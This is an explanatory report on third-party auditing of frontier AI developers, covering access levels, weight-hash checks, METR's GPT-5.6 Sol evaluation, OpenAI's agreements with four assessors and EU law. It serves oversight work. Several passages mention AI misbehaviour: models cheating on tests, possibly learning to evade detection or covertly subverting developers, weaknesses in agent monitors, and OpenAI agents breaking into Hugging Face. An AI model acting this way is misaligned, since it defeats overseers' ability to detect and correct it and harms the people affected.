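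*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different scale with a similar name. Its AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

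Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier model developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon but say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

An evaluator could have AL3 access and still provide little assurance. If she studies the weights but takes the developer's word that customers use the same model, her findings about the product depend on a claim she has not verified. She also cannot learn from the weights whether the company investigates incidents or follows its own release rules, so she would need internal records and staff interviews for that.

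Audits can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds, for example after the developer changes the model. Contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which might get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals.

### Access without a copy of the weights

A *research interface* lets evaluators study a model that stays on the developer's servers. An evaluator might use it to run a prompt, add a steering direction to the activations in one layer and read the output. The developer can record every request and limit what the interface returns. If the interface supports any analysis the evaluator wants, it provides de facto white-box access. However, the developer's staff have to build and maintain the interface, and an evaluator with a new method may have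 to wait for them to add support for it.

Evaluators can also work in the developer's offices. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents.

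The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

Being on site is also of limited use without enough time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

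*Confidential computing* uses hardware that runs a program in a protected area of memory, which other software on the machine cannot read. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines this hardware with a standard interface and a separate system for controlling outputs. The interface would give evaluators information about the model's internal computations without revealing the weights. The control system would limit how much anyone could extract from the protected area.

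In a hypothetical case where the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the system lets out at most one gigabyte a day, an evaluator would need almost three years to copy them. But a valuable training method might fit in a paragraph, so a size limit protects weights much better than it protects trade secrets.

The proposal describes the underlying hardware technology as ready, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious. They say privacy-preserving tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently, and this kind of protected hardware still requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

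All of these methods still require ordinary security. Hurel and colleagues also recommend logging evaluators' sessions, giving them only the access their task requires, and making their credentials expire automatically.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

Evaluation results apply to a product only if customers use the model that the evaluator tested. A developer could deliberately submit a safer model than the one it releases, but the two can also differ for innocent reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before its release.

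An evaluator with only black-box access can send the same prompts to the tested model and the deployed model and compare the answers. For example, the tested model might answer "A" to a question 60% of the time and the deployed model 50% of the time. With about 390 answers from each, a standard test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Using many questions makes the comparison more sensitive.

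Comparing responses can't prove whether two models have the same weights, because a new system prompt or filter could also cause a difference, and different models might respond alike to every prompt the evaluator tried. Hurel and colleagues also list such behavioural fingerprinting as a security risk, because it could help an outsider reconstruct a model's capabilities.

A *cryptographic hash* provides a stricter check. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single weight would almost certainly produce a different string. The check has three steps:

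1. During the evaluation, calculate the hash of the weights and record it.
2. After release, calculate the hash of the weights on the machines that serve customers.
3. Compare the two.

The evaluator learns nothing about the weights from the hash, so the developer can safely share it. The second step is the weak point, because a dishonest developer could repeat the old hash. Confidential-computing hardware can help by signing a statement of which program and files it loaded, a process called *remote attestation*. The evaluator would still need evidence that customers' requests go to those machines.

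If the evaluator's claim is about the whole product, the hash also has to cover the system prompt, filters and other settings. The hash changes if the developer compresses the weights to run the model more cheaply, and the evaluator then has to repeat at least some of the tests, even if the model behaves almost identically.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports specify the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and safeguards, and the software that runs it during the test. Readers can then see whether the tested configuration differs from the one they use, but these details don't verify what the developer supplied.

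### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what a leading outside evaluator received before the agreements of November 2026. METR had programmatic access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards. It could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model as an agent and answered questions about its safety claims.

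The model access was close to AL1 on the scale from Charnock and colleagues. METR doesn't list output probabilities, activations or fine-tuning in the access it received. Its report also doesn't describe any independent check that the "final" version was the one customers would get.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

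METR's access also limited what it could conclude about the model's alignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests. If a future model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot tell which is true through a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

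### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
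|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its actions, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
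| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and staff | Findings, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs using models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

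Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed, but readers may learn only that Apollo asked about something and OpenAI would not confirm it.

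One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A list of behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged would not be enough to support this claim, because the monitors may have missed some attempts. Apollo would also need to examine a sample of the activity that the monitors did not flag.

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI also reached a preliminary agreement on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

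Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information on how test results affect decisions to release them.

Goodfire's role looks more like helping OpenAI than auditing it, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. This could still make models safer. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on models' internals.

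### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics say the agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. This could discourage employees from raising problems that the assessors have not thought to ask about.

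Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and can often approve who is on assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that, under them, no assessor checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three know more than most critics about how OpenAI deals with evaluators, but they are in dispute with the company.

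OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers accepted independent assessments of their safety controls.

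OpenAI's reply explains why the first agreements might be limited, but they still don't give assessors the access an employee has. They do let assessors see training records and monitoring systems that METR did not list for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that is enough depends on the claim being assessed. Transluce can judge the quality of a set of tests without reading Slack, but an auditor would probably need to read it to find out whether managers ignored a warning.

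The employee-level access Anthropic has pledged would be a large change from its earlier practice. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. However, Anthropic had already given British and American government evaluators several versions of its filters and details of how they worked.

California sued OpenAI in the same month as the agreements. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A state that sues a company can ask the court to make the company hand over documents, which none of the four assessors can do.

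### What EU law provides

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

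The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer might dispute whether it has to provide them. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, up to the same maximum as for providers of high-risk systems.

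Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 since then.

Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Depending on the risk and the method, evaluators should also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results. For monitoring after release, the Code calls for access to chains of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

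The new agreements compare well with the Code on length of access. They give Transluce six weeks (30 business days) and Apollo four months (about 85 business days), whereas access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted only one week (five business days).

The Code is less clear about the depth of access. It requires "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 and conclude that AL1 is the minimum, though they accept that others may interpret the Code differently. On their reading, a developer could in some cases comply without giving outside evaluators access to the model's activations.
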